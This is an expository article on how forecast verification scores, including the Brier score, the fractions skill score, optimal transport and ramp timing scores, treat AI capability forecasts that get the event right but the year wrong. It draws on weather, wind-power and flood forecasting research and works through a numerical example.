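# Scoring AI forecasts that are right about events but wrong about timing

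## Timing errors and why common scores punish them twice

Forecast verification is the practice of measuring how well forecasts matched what later happened. Much of its theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters make predictions every day and learn within hours or days whether they were right. People who make forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) get far less practice. They typically predict that AI systems will be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, and it may then happen earlier or later. The most widely used scores seem to give these forecasts too little credit when only the timing is wrong.

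Suppose an AI capability arrives in 2028, and forecasts are scored over the years 2025 to 2030. Forecaster A predicted that it would arrive in 2027. Forecaster B predicted that it would not arrive by 2030. Forecaster C gave a 25% probability to each year from 2026 to 2029. The standard arithmetic scores B better than A, but most people would rank A higher, because anyone who prepared on A's advice was ready when the capability came and anyone who listened to B was not.

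### The terms

For scoring purposes, an event is something whose occurrence anyone can check against a statement made beforehand. In *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, asks for the place, the time range and an exact definition of the event. In the example, the time range is a calendar year, and the definition would be the test for whether the capability has arrived. Place has no close counterpart unless the forecast concerns a particular company or country.

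Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. If A wrote in 2024, A's lead time was three years. A timing error is the gap between the predicted date and the actual date of the event, which for A is one year. An amplitude error is the difference between the predicted and actual values on a given date. If the value is 1 for the year in which the capability arrives and 0 for any other year, A predicted 1 for 2027 and the true value was 0, so the amplitude error for that year is 1. On a graph with time along the bottom, a timing error is a horizontal gap and an amplitude error is a vertical one.

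Meteorologists sort yes/no forecasts into four categories, defined in the verification guide on the website of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. A hit is a predicted event that occurred, a miss is an event that occurred without a prediction, a false alarm is a predicted event that did not occur, and a correct negative is a case with neither a prediction nor an event. A has a false alarm in 2027, a miss in 2028 and four correct negatives. B has a miss in 2028 and five correct negatives. Measured by the share of years each got right, B scores five out of six and A scores four out of six, although neither has a hit. The guide warns about this measure because years without events dominate it when events are rare.

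Probability forecasts need a finer measure, such as the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A flat "yes" counts as 100% and a flat "no" as 0%.

A score means little unless you know how hard the task was, so verifiers compare it with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no insight to make. In weather forecasting, the usual baselines are random chance, the long-term average and "no change". Skill is the improvement over the baseline, commonly calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. B's forecast is the same as the "no change" baseline, since the capability does not exist yet and B predicted that this would continue.

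### Scoring the example year by year

The most direct way to score the three forecasters is to treat each year as a separate yes/no question ("does the capability arrive in this year?") and add up the squared errors.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| A's forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
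| B's forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C's forecast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

A's penalty is 1 for 2027 and another 1 for 2028. B's penalty is 1, for 2028 only. C's penalty is 0.5625 (0.75 squared) for 2028, plus 0.0625 for each of the three other years it gave some probability. Relative to the "no change" baseline, C has a skill of 0.25 and A has a skill of −1.

Meteorologists call what happened to A the double penalty. A's timing was off by a year, and the score counts that one error twice, as a false alarm when A predicted the event and as a miss when it happened. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describe the same effect in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*. A forecast that puts a rain shower in the wrong place or at the wrong time has twice the error of a "flat"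 forecast with no shower. The researchers add that a human judge would rank the flat forecast lower, especially when the displacement is small.

The size of the timing error makes no difference to the total. Had A said 2025, three years too early, the cells for 2025 and 2028 would each have added 1, and the total would again have been 2. A forecaster who improves from three years off to one year off therefore gets the same score. Baldwin and Kain (2006), in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, showed the same effect for areas on a map. They drew the forecast area and the observed area as two circles and slid them apart. The number of hits falls as the circles move apart and stays at zero once they no longer overlap. From then on, a measure such as the share of the event that the forecaster caught has the same value for a near miss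 as for a forecast on the far side of the map. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024), in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, treat this insensitivity to distance as a separate defect from the double counting.

A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over *k* years scores 1 − 1/*k* if the event happens in one of them. That is 0.5 for two years, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for all six. These scores are all below B's 1, which is why C does better than B. If the event happens outside the chosen years, the forecast scores 1 + 1/*k*, so C would have scored 1.25 if the capability had arrived in 2030.

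Some of A's penalty is fair, because A named one year as though it were certain and was wrong. The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe, since someone who believes in a 60% chance gets the best average result by stating 60%. But A could still score worse than B with a less confident forecast. Suppose A had put 60% on 2027 and 20% on each of the years beside it, which is a reasonable forecast with its peak one year early. The total would be 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.04, still slightly worse than saying that nothing would happen. The score doesn't account for distance from the event, so the 60% adds the same penalty in the year next to the event as it would in any other wrong year.

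### How weather forecasters met the problem

The double penalty became a practical problem when computers grew fast enough to run weather models on fine grids. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates one value per box, so a model with 100 km boxes cannot represent a thunderstorm, while one with 4 km boxes can. Forecasters expected the finer models to score better. Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, running the University of Washington's forecasting system over western Washington State for two years at grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km. Rain forecasts scored better at 12 km than at 36 km, but generally worse at 4 km than at 12 km.

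Some of that decline was real, because the 4 km model produced too much rain on the windward slopes of the mountains. In a later version of the study, *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce More Skillful Forecasts?* (2002), Mass and colleagues added a case in which the score was at fault. Their 4 km model had produced weather structures with more realistic form and strength, but the usual statistics did not show this improvement because the forecast had a small timing error. *Verification of temporal variations in mesoscale numerical wind forecasts* examined the same suspicion for wind, that fine detail becomes a "liability" under measures that sharply penalise small errors in time or place. Using a set of measures designed to be increasingly tolerant of timing errors, it found that the finer grid did improve the forecasts, most of all for wind blowing across mountain barriers.

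The gap in scores can be large. In *Assessing high resolution forecasts using fuzzy verification methods*, Ebert (2007) showed an audience of verification specialists two forecasts of one day's rain around Sydney and asked which they would rather use. The 5 km model had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 13.0, and the 100 km model had 4.6.

Goeber and Wilson illustrate the problem in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* with a map of nine boxes. Rain falls in one box. A sharp forecast puts the right amount in the wrong box, and a blurred forecast spreads the same amount over four boxes, one of which is correct. If any rain above 1 mm counts, the sharp forecast has no hits, one miss and one false alarm, while the blurred forecast has one hit and three false alarms. On a standard measure that corrects for lucky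 hits, the blurred forecast scores 0.16 and the sharp one −0.06. If only rain above 4 mm counts, the blurred forecast predicts no event. Like B, it then has a single miss, and it still scores higher than the sharp forecast.

Goeber and Wilson, who worked at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, argue that whether the sharp forecast is better depends on the user. Someone who would be badly harmed by an unannounced event will rank the same two forecasts differently from someone who would be badly harmed by a false alarm. Likewise, a reader who would have been ruined by acting a year too soon had good reason to prefer B to A. They also argue that the sharp model can produce heavy rain and may put it in the right box next time, while the blurred model may never produce heavy rain, in which case it will miss every heavy storm. Similarly, the method that led A to 2027 could lead A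 to the right year for the next capability, which a habit of saying "not by 2030" cannot do.

In *Beyond Correlation and RMSE*, Gilleland (2024) attributes the poor results of fine-grid models in this period more to the measures used than to any superiority of coarse-grid models. Besides the double penalty, Gilleland points out that a finer grid has many more boxes and so many more chances to be wrong. A forecaster who gives the month of an AI milestone has the same disadvantage against one who gives only the decade. New measures address this problem by comparing whole neighbourhoods instead of single boxes. One of these is the fractions skill score, which the next section explains.

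### Why squared error favours blur

Behind these cases lies a general result about squared error. Take any series of forecasts and the matching series of observations. Let *F* be the standard deviation of the forecasts, meaning how far they typically lie from their own average, and *O* the standard deviation of the observations. Let *r* be the correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Let *b* be the difference between the two averages. Then

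mean squared error = *b*² + *F*² + *O*² − 2*rFO*

If *r* is held fixed, since it reflects how well the forecaster can place events, the error is smallest when *F* = *rO*. Antonio (2026) derives the result in this form in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* and adds that when *r* is zero or negative, the best forecast is completely flat. Goeber and Wilson describe how a forecaster could use this to cheat, by reducing the variability of the forecast by (1 − *r*) × 100%. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecaster improves the score by making every peak and trough 40% smaller than the real ones, without learning anything new about the weather.

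A peak in the forecast reduces the error when it coincides with a real peak and increases it when it does not. If the forecaster often misplaces peaks, extra height adds more error in the wrong places than it removes in the right ones. The best height is the one at which these two amounts balance, and it is lower for forecasters who are less able to place events.

The formula also shows that a flat forecast beats a realistic one whenever *r* is below one half. A forecast with the right average and the full natural variability has an error of 2*O*²(1 − *r*), while a flat forecast at the right average has an error of *O*². Goeber and Wilson reach the same threshold using a block of rain that covers half the area. The forecast block must overlap at least three quarters of the real one to beat a constant forecast of half the rain everywhere. Similarly, if a storm lasts four hours out of eight,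 the forecast can be at most an hour early or late.

The running example fits the formula exactly. A's six yearly values have a correlation of −0.2 with the outcomes, so flattening A's forecast to one sixth in every year improves its score the most, lowering the total from 2 to 0.83. C's values have a correlation of about 0.32 with the outcomes, and their standard deviation is also about 0.32 times the observed one, so C is already at the optimum. The same is true of any forecast that spreads probability evenly over a set of years that includes the right one.

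C's 25% and a blurred rain map therefore score alike, but they mean different things. C's 25% expresses uncertainty about when a single sharp event will happen, not a prediction that a quarter of the capability will arrive each year. It is an honest answer if C had no grounds for preferring one of the four years. A map with light drizzle over a whole county, issued as the single best forecast on a day of isolated storms, describes weather that will not occur. Under squared error, C scores better than A for admitting ignorance, but the drizzle map also scores better than the misplaced storm, even though everybody knows the drizzle map is false.

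### The same problem in AI weather models

With AI weather models, the double penalty affects how forecasts are made as well as how they are graded. Developers train such a model by adjusting it until its errors on decades of past weather are as small as possible. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the error measure is squared error, the best single forecast is the average of all the futures that remain possible. When those futures contain sharp storms in slightly different places, their average is a wide, weak storm.

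Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, observed this by tracking features about 400 km across throughout the training of a version of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. Early on, the model weakened these features. It then restored part of their strength as it learned to place them, so strength and placement stayed closely in step, as the formula requires. In the finished model's five-day forecasts, variability was clearly lower than in the real atmosphere at all scales below about 1,250 km, even though the model's grid points are less than 30 km apart. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of the right position but made it unrealistically weak.

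To fix this, Subich and colleagues split the squared error into a part due to wrong strength and a part due to wrong placement, then changed the formula so that weakening a feature no longer offsets the penalty for misplacing it. After a short round of further training, the storms regained realistic strength and their positions were as accurate as before. They report a new effective resolution of 160 km, though they had to define it differently because the retrained model has slightly too much fine detail at long lead times instead of too little.

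The penalty is largest for small, sharp features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the squared error of a displaced wave as proportional to 1 minus the cosine of the shift, measured relative to the wavelength. For small shifts, this error grows with the square of the shift and shrinks with the square of the wavelength. A 50 km displacement therefore produces about 1,300 times more error for a storm system with 200 waves around the globe than for a planetary wave with five (the small-shift approximation gives 1,600). Similarly, an AI forecast that is a year off adds little error in any one year if it predicts a slowly rising benchmark average, but incurs the full double penalty if it predicts a yes/no milestone.

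Models trained to make one forecast at a time still produce blurred forecasts, as *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) found with storms. The leading global systems now make many forecasts at once and use a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which assesses the whole spread of forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to train Google's operational model and notes that ECMWF's AI ensemble takes a related approach. With this approach, each forecast can show a sharp storm, and the differences among the forecasts show the uncertainty about where it will be.

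### What differs for AI capabilities

Most AI milestones happen only once, so a forecast has a single event to match. A's forecast for 2027 was plainly about the event that happened in 2028. This makes it safer to treat A's error as one of timing than it would be in meteorology, where it can be unclear whether a forecast storm and an observed storm are the same. Gilleland describes a predicted rain area lying between two real ones, which might be a displaced version of either or a false alarm accompanied by two misses.

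Milestones are also rarely undone. A capability that arrived in 2028 is normally still there in 2030, so someone who prepared for it a year early only had to wait, whereas someone who prepared a day early for a passing storm may have to prepare again. Yearly cells omit this permanence because they record nothing after the year of arrival. One way to include it is to score forecasts of whether the event has happened by each deadline and add up the scores, as a later section does.

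There are also few AI milestones to score forecasts against. A weather service can check a model against thousands of storms, estimate *r* with some confidence, and notice if the model never produces heavy rain. It can also use a long-term average as a baseline. An event that has never happened has no such average, so the baseline has to be "no change" or the continuation of a trend. The running example has only one event, so its correlations rest on six yearly values, only one of which is not zero. When events are this rare, a forecaster who always says "not yet" can go a long time without a mistake. At the end of 2027, before the capability had arrived, B's total squared error was 0, C's was 0.125 and A's was 1.

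## How weather forecasters score events in the wrong place or at the wrong hour

Meteorologists have two main ways of giving credit to a forecast that was nearly right. They can count a forecast as correct if the event happens nearby, or they can pair each forecast event with a real one and measure the gap between them. Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues, in *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, describe a test of both approaches on simple shapes that stood for areas of rain. In two of the test forecasts, the rain area had the right size and shape but lay too far to one side. One just touched the real area and the other was about 800 km off. These two forecasts received identical results on thirteen traditional scores. Another forecast, with a rain area eight times too large, beat both on several of those scores because its rain area partly overlapped the real one.

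The newer methods did distinguish the near miss from the distant forecast. Methods that pair or morph events measured the displacement directly. Methods that widen the target showed it indirectly. The near miss became useful at scales above 200 km, the distance between the forecast and observed areas, while the distant forecast had no skill at any reasonable scale.

### Widening the target

The best-known score of this kind is the fractions skill score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean described in 2008 in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*. It compares rain forecasts with radar images. The grader picks a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain, and marks each box on both maps with 1 if the rain reached it and 0 if it didn't. The grader then chooses a window, say five boxes by five, and replaces each box's value with the fraction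 of 1s in the window centred on it. In an example Roberts and Lean give, the forecast is wrong about the central box but counts as correct for the window, because each map has six wet boxes out of 25.

The next step is to compare the forecast fractions *f* with the observed fractions *o* over the whole map:

FSS = 1 − Σ(*f* − *o*)² / (Σ*f*² + Σ*o*²)

The denominator is the largest squared error these fractions could produce, which happens when the forecast and observed fractions never overlap. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the fractions are the same everywhere. The grader repeats the calculation with wider and wider windows to find the smallest one at which the forecast is useful. Roberts and Lean set the threshold for a useful score at 0.5 + *p*/2, where *p* is the share of boxes in which the event occurred, so the threshold is close to 0.5 for rare events.

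The same steps work in time, with years in place of boxes. Suppose an event happens *d* years away from its forecast date and the window is *n* years wide. The event falls inside *n* different windows, each of which then has an observed fraction of 1/*n*. The forecast date also falls inside *n* windows, shifted by *d* years. If *n* is at least as large as *d*, then *d* windows contain only the event and *d* windows contain only the forecast, so the squared differences add up to 2*d*/*n*². The denominator is 2/*n*. Dividing one by the other gives *d*/*n*, and so

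FSS = 1 − *d*/*n*

If the window is narrower than the timing error, the score is 0. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) reports the same formula for narrow bands of rain.

Forecaster A predicted that a capability would arrive in 2027, and it arrived in 2028, so *d* is 1. A scores 0 with a one-year window, 0.67 with a three-year window and 0.80 with a five-year window. Forecaster B predicted no event, so *f* is 0 everywhere, the numerator equals the denominator, and B scores 0 with any window. The score now also depends on the size of the timing error. A forecaster who had predicted 2025 would still score 0 with a three-year window and only 0.40 with a five-year window.

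The formula holds only if the windows don't reach the ends of the record. With a seven-year window, every window centred on a year from 2025 to 2030 contains both 2027 and 2028, so A would get a perfect score for a forecast that was a year off.

Setting 1 − *d*/*n* equal to 0.5 gives *n* = 2*d*, so a forecast of a rare event becomes useful once the window (*n*) is twice as wide as the error (*d*). Roberts and Lean found this by shifting a one-box-wide band of rain by 1, 3, 11 and 21 boxes. They treat this width as the finest scale at which forecasters should present a forecast. By that rule, an AI forecaster whose dates are typically two years off should publish four-year ranges rather than single years.

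On this score, fine-grid weather models could beat coarse ones, which had often looked better on box-by-box measures. Roberts and Lean ran the Met Office model at grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km on ten days of summer storms. The 1 km version was the most skilful at scales above roughly 10 to 15 km. Its forecasts became useful at scales of about 40 to 70 km, 10 to 20 km finer than those of the 12 km version. The 4 km version was little better than the 12 km one.

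How far ahead a forecast stays useful depends on the event as well as the size of the window. In *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, Haiden and Lledó (2023) scored ECMWF's daily rain forecasts for Europe over windows of different sizes. For 1 mm of rain in December 2019, the forecasts were useful at nearly every scale and lead time up to ten days. In June 2019, they stopped being useful after eight or nine days, even with windows of 100 to 200 km. For 20 mm, the forecasts had some skill in winter, but only at short lead times and large scales, and little in summer. Much of the improvement from widening the window came from the first step, from a single grid box to a three-by-three block.

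Most of this work widens the target only in space. Duc, Saito and Seko also widened it in time in *Spatial-temporal fractions verification for high-resolution ensemble forecasts*. They used windows of one, three and five hours to score forecasts of hourly rain over central Japan in the summer of 2010. A 20 km window lasting five hours gave about the same score as a 60 km window lasting one hour, so each extra hour of tolerance was worth about 10 km. They suggest that the models may have misjudged the speed of moving rain by about 10 km per hour. They could not tell whether the rain came early or late, because each window extends equally far forward and backward in time. Likewise, in the running example, a forecast of 2029 would score the same as A's forecast of 2027.

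### What a wider target still rewards

The line at 0.5 + *p*/2 is poorly justified. Antonio and Aitchison show that its derivation uses one kind of reference forecast in the numerator and another in the denominator, and that forecasts below the line can have considerable skill. They prefer to compare each score with that of a random forecast given the same window, since wider windows produce more chance hits.

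Antonio proves that the fractions skill score (FSS) often gives a higher score to a forecast with too many events than to one with the right number. For rain, the fix is to replace the fixed threshold with a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of boxes on each map, so that the forecast and observed maps contain equally many events. This doesn't work for an AI milestone, which either has or hasn't arrived and so has no percentiles. For yes/no events, Antonio recommends the Brier divergence skill score, which uses the same windows but divides the forecast's squared error by that of an outside baseline.

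The other way is to blur the forecast by making its fractions more uniform than the real ones. This usually improves both scores, though the FSS is less sensitive to it. When the correlation between forecast and observed fractions is 0.5, Antonio finds that blurring can add about 0.1 to the Brier divergence score and no more than about 0.01 to the FSS.

The running example shows both effects. The table uses "no change" as the baseline for the Brier divergence score and adds two invented forecasts. One gives both 2027 and 2029 as years of arrival, and the other is the softened version of A's forecast from the previous section.

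| Forecast | FSS, 1 year | FSS, 3 years | FSS, 5 years | Brier divergence, 1 year | Brier divergence, 3 years | Brier divergence, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2027 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| B: not by 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 25% a year, 2026 to 2029 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Both 2027 and 2029 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| A softened: 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

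With a three-year window, the forecast that named two wrong years gets a better FSS than A, who named only one. The Brier divergence score corrects this and gives the double forecast no higher a score than saying nothing. But at three years, softening A's forecast raises the Brier divergence score by 0.21 and the FSS by only 0.08. Some of this gain is fair, because the softened forecast put 20% on the right year.

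For a forecast that names one year for one event, the Brier divergence score in the table always equals 2 × FSS − 1, so a forecast with an FSS of 0.5 scores the same as "no change". The useful line therefore has a clear meaning for AI milestones, despite the faults in its derivation. A date that is *d* years off beats "no change" only for someone who can tolerate a window more than 2*d* years wide.

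C does best in every column. To score C, the grader can treat it as four equally likely forecasts of one year each. Duc and colleagues treat an ensemble this way, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters now routinely use probability versions of the FSS. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare StormScope, an AI model from Nvidia, with a leading American storm model over 929 forecasts. For moderate to heavy rain, StormScope's score stayed above 0.5 for 160 minutes, and the older model's for 80 minutes.

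### Matching events and measuring the shift

The alternative is to pair A's predicted date of 2027 with the actual date of 2028 and report a timing error of one year. The error is in units anyone can understand, and it shows whether the forecast was early or late. But the grader needs one rule for matching events and another for handling unmatched ones.

One solution is to deform one map until it resembles the other. *A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique* (Keil and Craig, 2009) does this with optical flow, an image-processing method that assigns each point an arrow showing where its contents should move. The average length of the arrows is the displacement error. The remaining difference between the deformed forecast and the observations is the amplitude error, and the displacement and amplitude score combines the two in one number. One advantage, according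 to LMU Munich's *Forecast Verification* page, is that nobody has to identify separate storms and pair them up, which is often subjective.

The grader sets a maximum search distance, and the arrows can't connect events that are farther apart than that. Keil and Craig therefore morph in both directions. Moving the forecast onto the observations reveals real events that nobody forecast, and moving the observations onto the forecast reveals false alarms. In Keil and Craig's *FQM*, a talk on an earlier version of the measure, a complete miss counts as an amplitude error of 100%.

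Suppose the search limit in the running example is three years and a timing error counts as a share of that limit. A then has a displacement error of one third and no amplitude error, while B has an amplitude error of 100%. A forecast of 2024 would fall outside the limit and count as both a miss and a false alarm. The double penalty still applies, but only to forecasts too far off to be about the same event. For a yes/no milestone, the amplitude error is either 0 or 100%. It is more informative for quantities such as benchmark scores, which can rise at the right time by the wrong amount.

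Another approach, structure-amplitude-location (SAL), compares whole maps using three numbers. Structure compares the size and shape of the rain areas, amplitude compares the total rain, and location compares where the rain lies relative to its overall centre. SAL doesn't score unmatched events individually; an extra storm in the forecast, for example, raises the total and shifts the centre. For a list of AI milestones, amplitude would show whether the forecaster expected too many, and location would show whether the forecaster dated them too early on average. But if the forecast placed one milestone two years early and another two years late, the errors would cancel and the centre would be exactly right.

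Optimal transport avoids this cancellation by adding up distances. It treats the forecast rain as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to move it so that it forms the observed pile. The average distance moved is the error. An exact answer is slow to compute for maps with millions of points, so Skok and Lledó (2024), in *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts*, use a faster approximation, the precipitation attribution distance. It works as follows:

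1. Scale both maps so that they contain the same total amount of rain.
2. Pick a wet point at random on one map and find the nearest wet point on the other.
3. Match as much rain as the two points have in common, record the amount and the distance, and subtract the matched rain from both.
4. Repeat, starting from the other map each time, until no rain is left.
5. Average the recorded distances, giving more weight to larger amounts.

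Skok and Lledó made 40,896 comparisons using seven years of ECMWF forecasts. The location error grew steadily with lead time in every region they studied. Because of the scaling in step 1, a forecast with the right pattern but twice the real rain has an error of zero. The scaling also means the method has to match all the rain, so it pairs forecast rain that has no real counterpart with observed rain elsewhere, however far away.

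Francis, Cotter and Mittermaier (2024), in *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification*, drop the requirement that forecast and observed rain have equal totals. Their method penalizes moving rain by the square of the distance, and it can also create or destroy rain for a separate penalty. A setting called the reach controls how far rain can move before creating or destroying it gives a smaller penalty. Rain with no counterpart, or only a very distant one, therefore counts as an error in amount. They also point out that in one dimension the ordinary transport problem reduces to sorting. For dates, the plan with the smallest total penalty pairs the earliest forecast with the earliest event, the second with the second, and so on.

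None of this gives an obvious answer for B, who named no date. In *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance*, Gilleland (2021) explains that most distance measures fail when one map is empty, because there is no event to measure the distance to. Gilleland proposes multiplying the number of boxes in which the two maps disagree by the total distance from each map's events to the nearest event on the other. When one map is empty, a large number, such as the number of boxes on the map, replaces the missing distance.

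A's forecast differs from the outcome in two years, and the distances add up to two, so the product is 4. B's differs in one year, and the record covers six years, so the product is 6. Lower is better, so A wins. If A had been two years off, its product would have been 8 and B would have won. Over a 20-year record, B's product would be 20, and A would still win if it were four years off. Whether A beats B therefore depends on how many years the grader chose to include.

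### A score for sudden changes in wind power

Wind power forecasting offers a closer parallel to AI milestones, because the place is fixed and only the time can be wrong. A ramp is a large, rapid change in power output. Grid operators need to know when ramps will happen so they can have other power ready. In *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events in the Belgian Offshore Zone*, Meng, Smet and colleagues (2025) studied ramps at 11 wind farms off the Belgian coast. They compared Belgium's operational weather model with a version that accounts for turbines slowing the wind for one another, and they converted its wind forecasts into power using either a standard formula or machine learning.

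Low average error did not mean that a forecast predicted the ramps well. The machine-learning versions had the lowest average error in total power, but their error in hour-to-hour changes was 6.0% to 6.1% of capacity, slightly above the standard formula's 5.9%. All the models underestimated how sharply power changed within an hour.

Meng and colleagues first counted hits, misses and false alarms with two buffers. A time buffer accepts a forecast ramp that comes slightly early or late, and a power buffer accepts one that is slightly too small. Without buffers, all the models scored very low. Scores improved markedly with a tolerance of one hour in time and 20% in size, so the models had often predicted a ramp but got its timing or size slightly wrong. For the largest ramps, extending the time buffer helped only up to a point, because some forecasts contained no large enough change at any hour.

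A wide buffer can also credit one forecast with two events. In one case, a model predicted a 35.4% drop in power 22.5 hours ahead. Real drops of similar size came at 20.5 hours and at 17 hours. With a two-hour buffer, the forecast matched the drop at 20.5 hours, and the one at 17 hours counted as a miss. With a 5.5-hour buffer, both drops counted as hits, although the model had predicted only one. With the one-hour buffer used for the main results, this double counting never occurred for ramps larger than 15% and occurred in a few cases for ramps of 10%.

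Their second tool, the Ramp Alignment Score, measures timing directly. The grader cuts the forecast period into separate windows of *T* time steps and notes the step at which the first large enough ramp occurs, both in the forecast and in reality. If there is no ramp, the grader writes 0. The score for the window is

RAS = |*t*(forecast) − *t*(observed)| / *T*

and lower is better. With three-hour windows, the models that accounted for the turbines' effect on one another scored better than the operational model at most ramp sizes. Timing errors followed a daily cycle, and sudden drops in power were slightly harder to time than sudden rises.

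If the six years of the running example form one window, 2025 is step 1 and the capability arrives at step 4. A predicted step 3 and scores 1/6, or 0.17. B predicted no event, which is coded as 0, and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Most people would expect A to rank ahead of B, but the ranking depends on the date of the event. A miss gets only a small penalty when the event comes early in the window, because the early steps are close to 0. Had the capability arrived in 2025, B would have scored 0.17 and a forecast of 2027 would have scored a worse 0.33.

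Cutting the same record into two three-year windows also reverses the ranking. A's forecast then falls at step 3 of the first window, in which nothing happened, and receives the full penalty of 1. The event falls at step 1 of the second window, in which A predicted nothing, and adds a penalty of 0.33. A's average penalty is 0.67 and B's is 0.17. The boundary between 2027 and 2028 brings back the double penalty by separating A's forecast from the event. The fractions skill score avoids this because it uses a window centred on every year.

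Meng and colleagues also found that average scores for the largest ramps were close to 0. These scores look excellent because such ramps are rare, so empty windows dominate the average. Quiet years had the same effect on the share of years that each forecaster got right.

### Scoring a list of AI milestones

AI forecasters often publish several dated predictions at once. Suppose A forecast four milestones, including V, the capability from the running example, and a fifth milestone, Z, arrived that A had not mentioned.

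| Milestone | A's forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2027 | 2028 | Forecast one year too early |
| W | 2026 | 2026 | Exact |
| X | 2028 | 2026 | Forecast two years too late |
| Y | 2029 | Not by 2030 | False alarm |
| Z | None | 2029 | Miss |

Matching by name gives an average timing error of one year for V, W and X, plus one false alarm and one miss. To calculate the FSS, the grader gives each milestone its own timeline, sums the numerators and the denominators separately over all five, and then divides. A scores 0.25 with a one-year window, 0.50 with three years and 0.60 with five. Away from the ends of the record, the score cannot exceed 0.75, because Y and Z have no match at any window width.

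If the grader compares only the dates, not the names, A looks far better. The forecasts are for 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the events happened in 2026, 2026, 2028 and 2029. Optimal transport pairs the two lists in date order, which gives an average error of a quarter of a year. The miss and the false alarm disappear because the forecast for Y is paired with the arrival of Z. This is reasonable for rain, since any forecast rain can be matched with any rain that fell. Milestones are not interchangeable, so a transport distance on dates alone can at best show whether overall progress came at about the expected rate.

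A grader can match predicted events to actual ones by name only when the forecast describes the event precisely. Suppose Y was "an AI system makes a major discovery in biology" and Z was an AI discovery in chemistry that biologists quickly put to use. A generous grader could accept Z as the event A predicted. The false alarm and the miss would then become an exact hit, the average timing error would fall from 1 to 0.75 years, and the three-year FSS would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. That one judgement would change the score more than widening the window from three years to five would.

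Choosing the candidate nearest the forecast date is even worse. If events in 2026, 2028 and 2030 could all count as the predicted event, then every forecast from 2025 to 2031 is within a year of one of them. The ramp score uses a better rule. It takes the first event that passes a threshold fixed in advance, regardless of the forecast date. The storm-matching procedure of Pathak and colleagues has another useful safeguard. It accepts matches within ten minutes, but a storm that already existed when the forecast began cannot count as the new storm that the model predicted. Likewise, a capability that existed before A published the list should not count as a hit for A.

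Even with perfect matching, five milestones are very few. Leaving out X would halve the average timing error, and one early date and one late date are not enough to tell whether A tends to be early. With a single event, the FSS is just the timing error rescaled, because 1 − *d*/*n* depends only on the error and the window the grader chose.

The false alarm for Y is also provisional. If no storm arrives on Tuesday, a forecast of a Tuesday storm remains a false alarm, but a capability that hasn't arrived by 2030 may still arrive in 2031. Y would then have a timing error of two years, and A's average would rise from 1 year to 1.25. Until then, the average leaves Y out because it covers only milestones that have already happened, so forecasts that were much too early are the most likely to be missing from it.

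## How hydrologists measure timing and size errors separately

A hydrograph is a graph of a river's flow over time, usually in cubic metres per second (m³/s) at a single gauge. The line is low and nearly flat most of the time, but after heavy rain it climbs steeply to a peak and then falls more slowly. As with wind farms, the place is fixed, so a flood forecast can only be wrong about when the water comes and how much comes. A forecast of an AI benchmark score can go wrong in the same two ways, so hydrographs are a better guide to benchmark curves than rain maps are.

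People who use flood forecasts care about different errors, so no single number would satisfy all of them. Ehret and Zehe (2011), in *Series distance*, imagine a meeting after a flood. The head of dike defence complains that the forecast peak was higher than the dike, so crews piled up sandbags for nothing. The operator of a flood reservoir says the forecast rise came at the right time, but the forecast flood lasted too long, so he kept storage space empty in vain.

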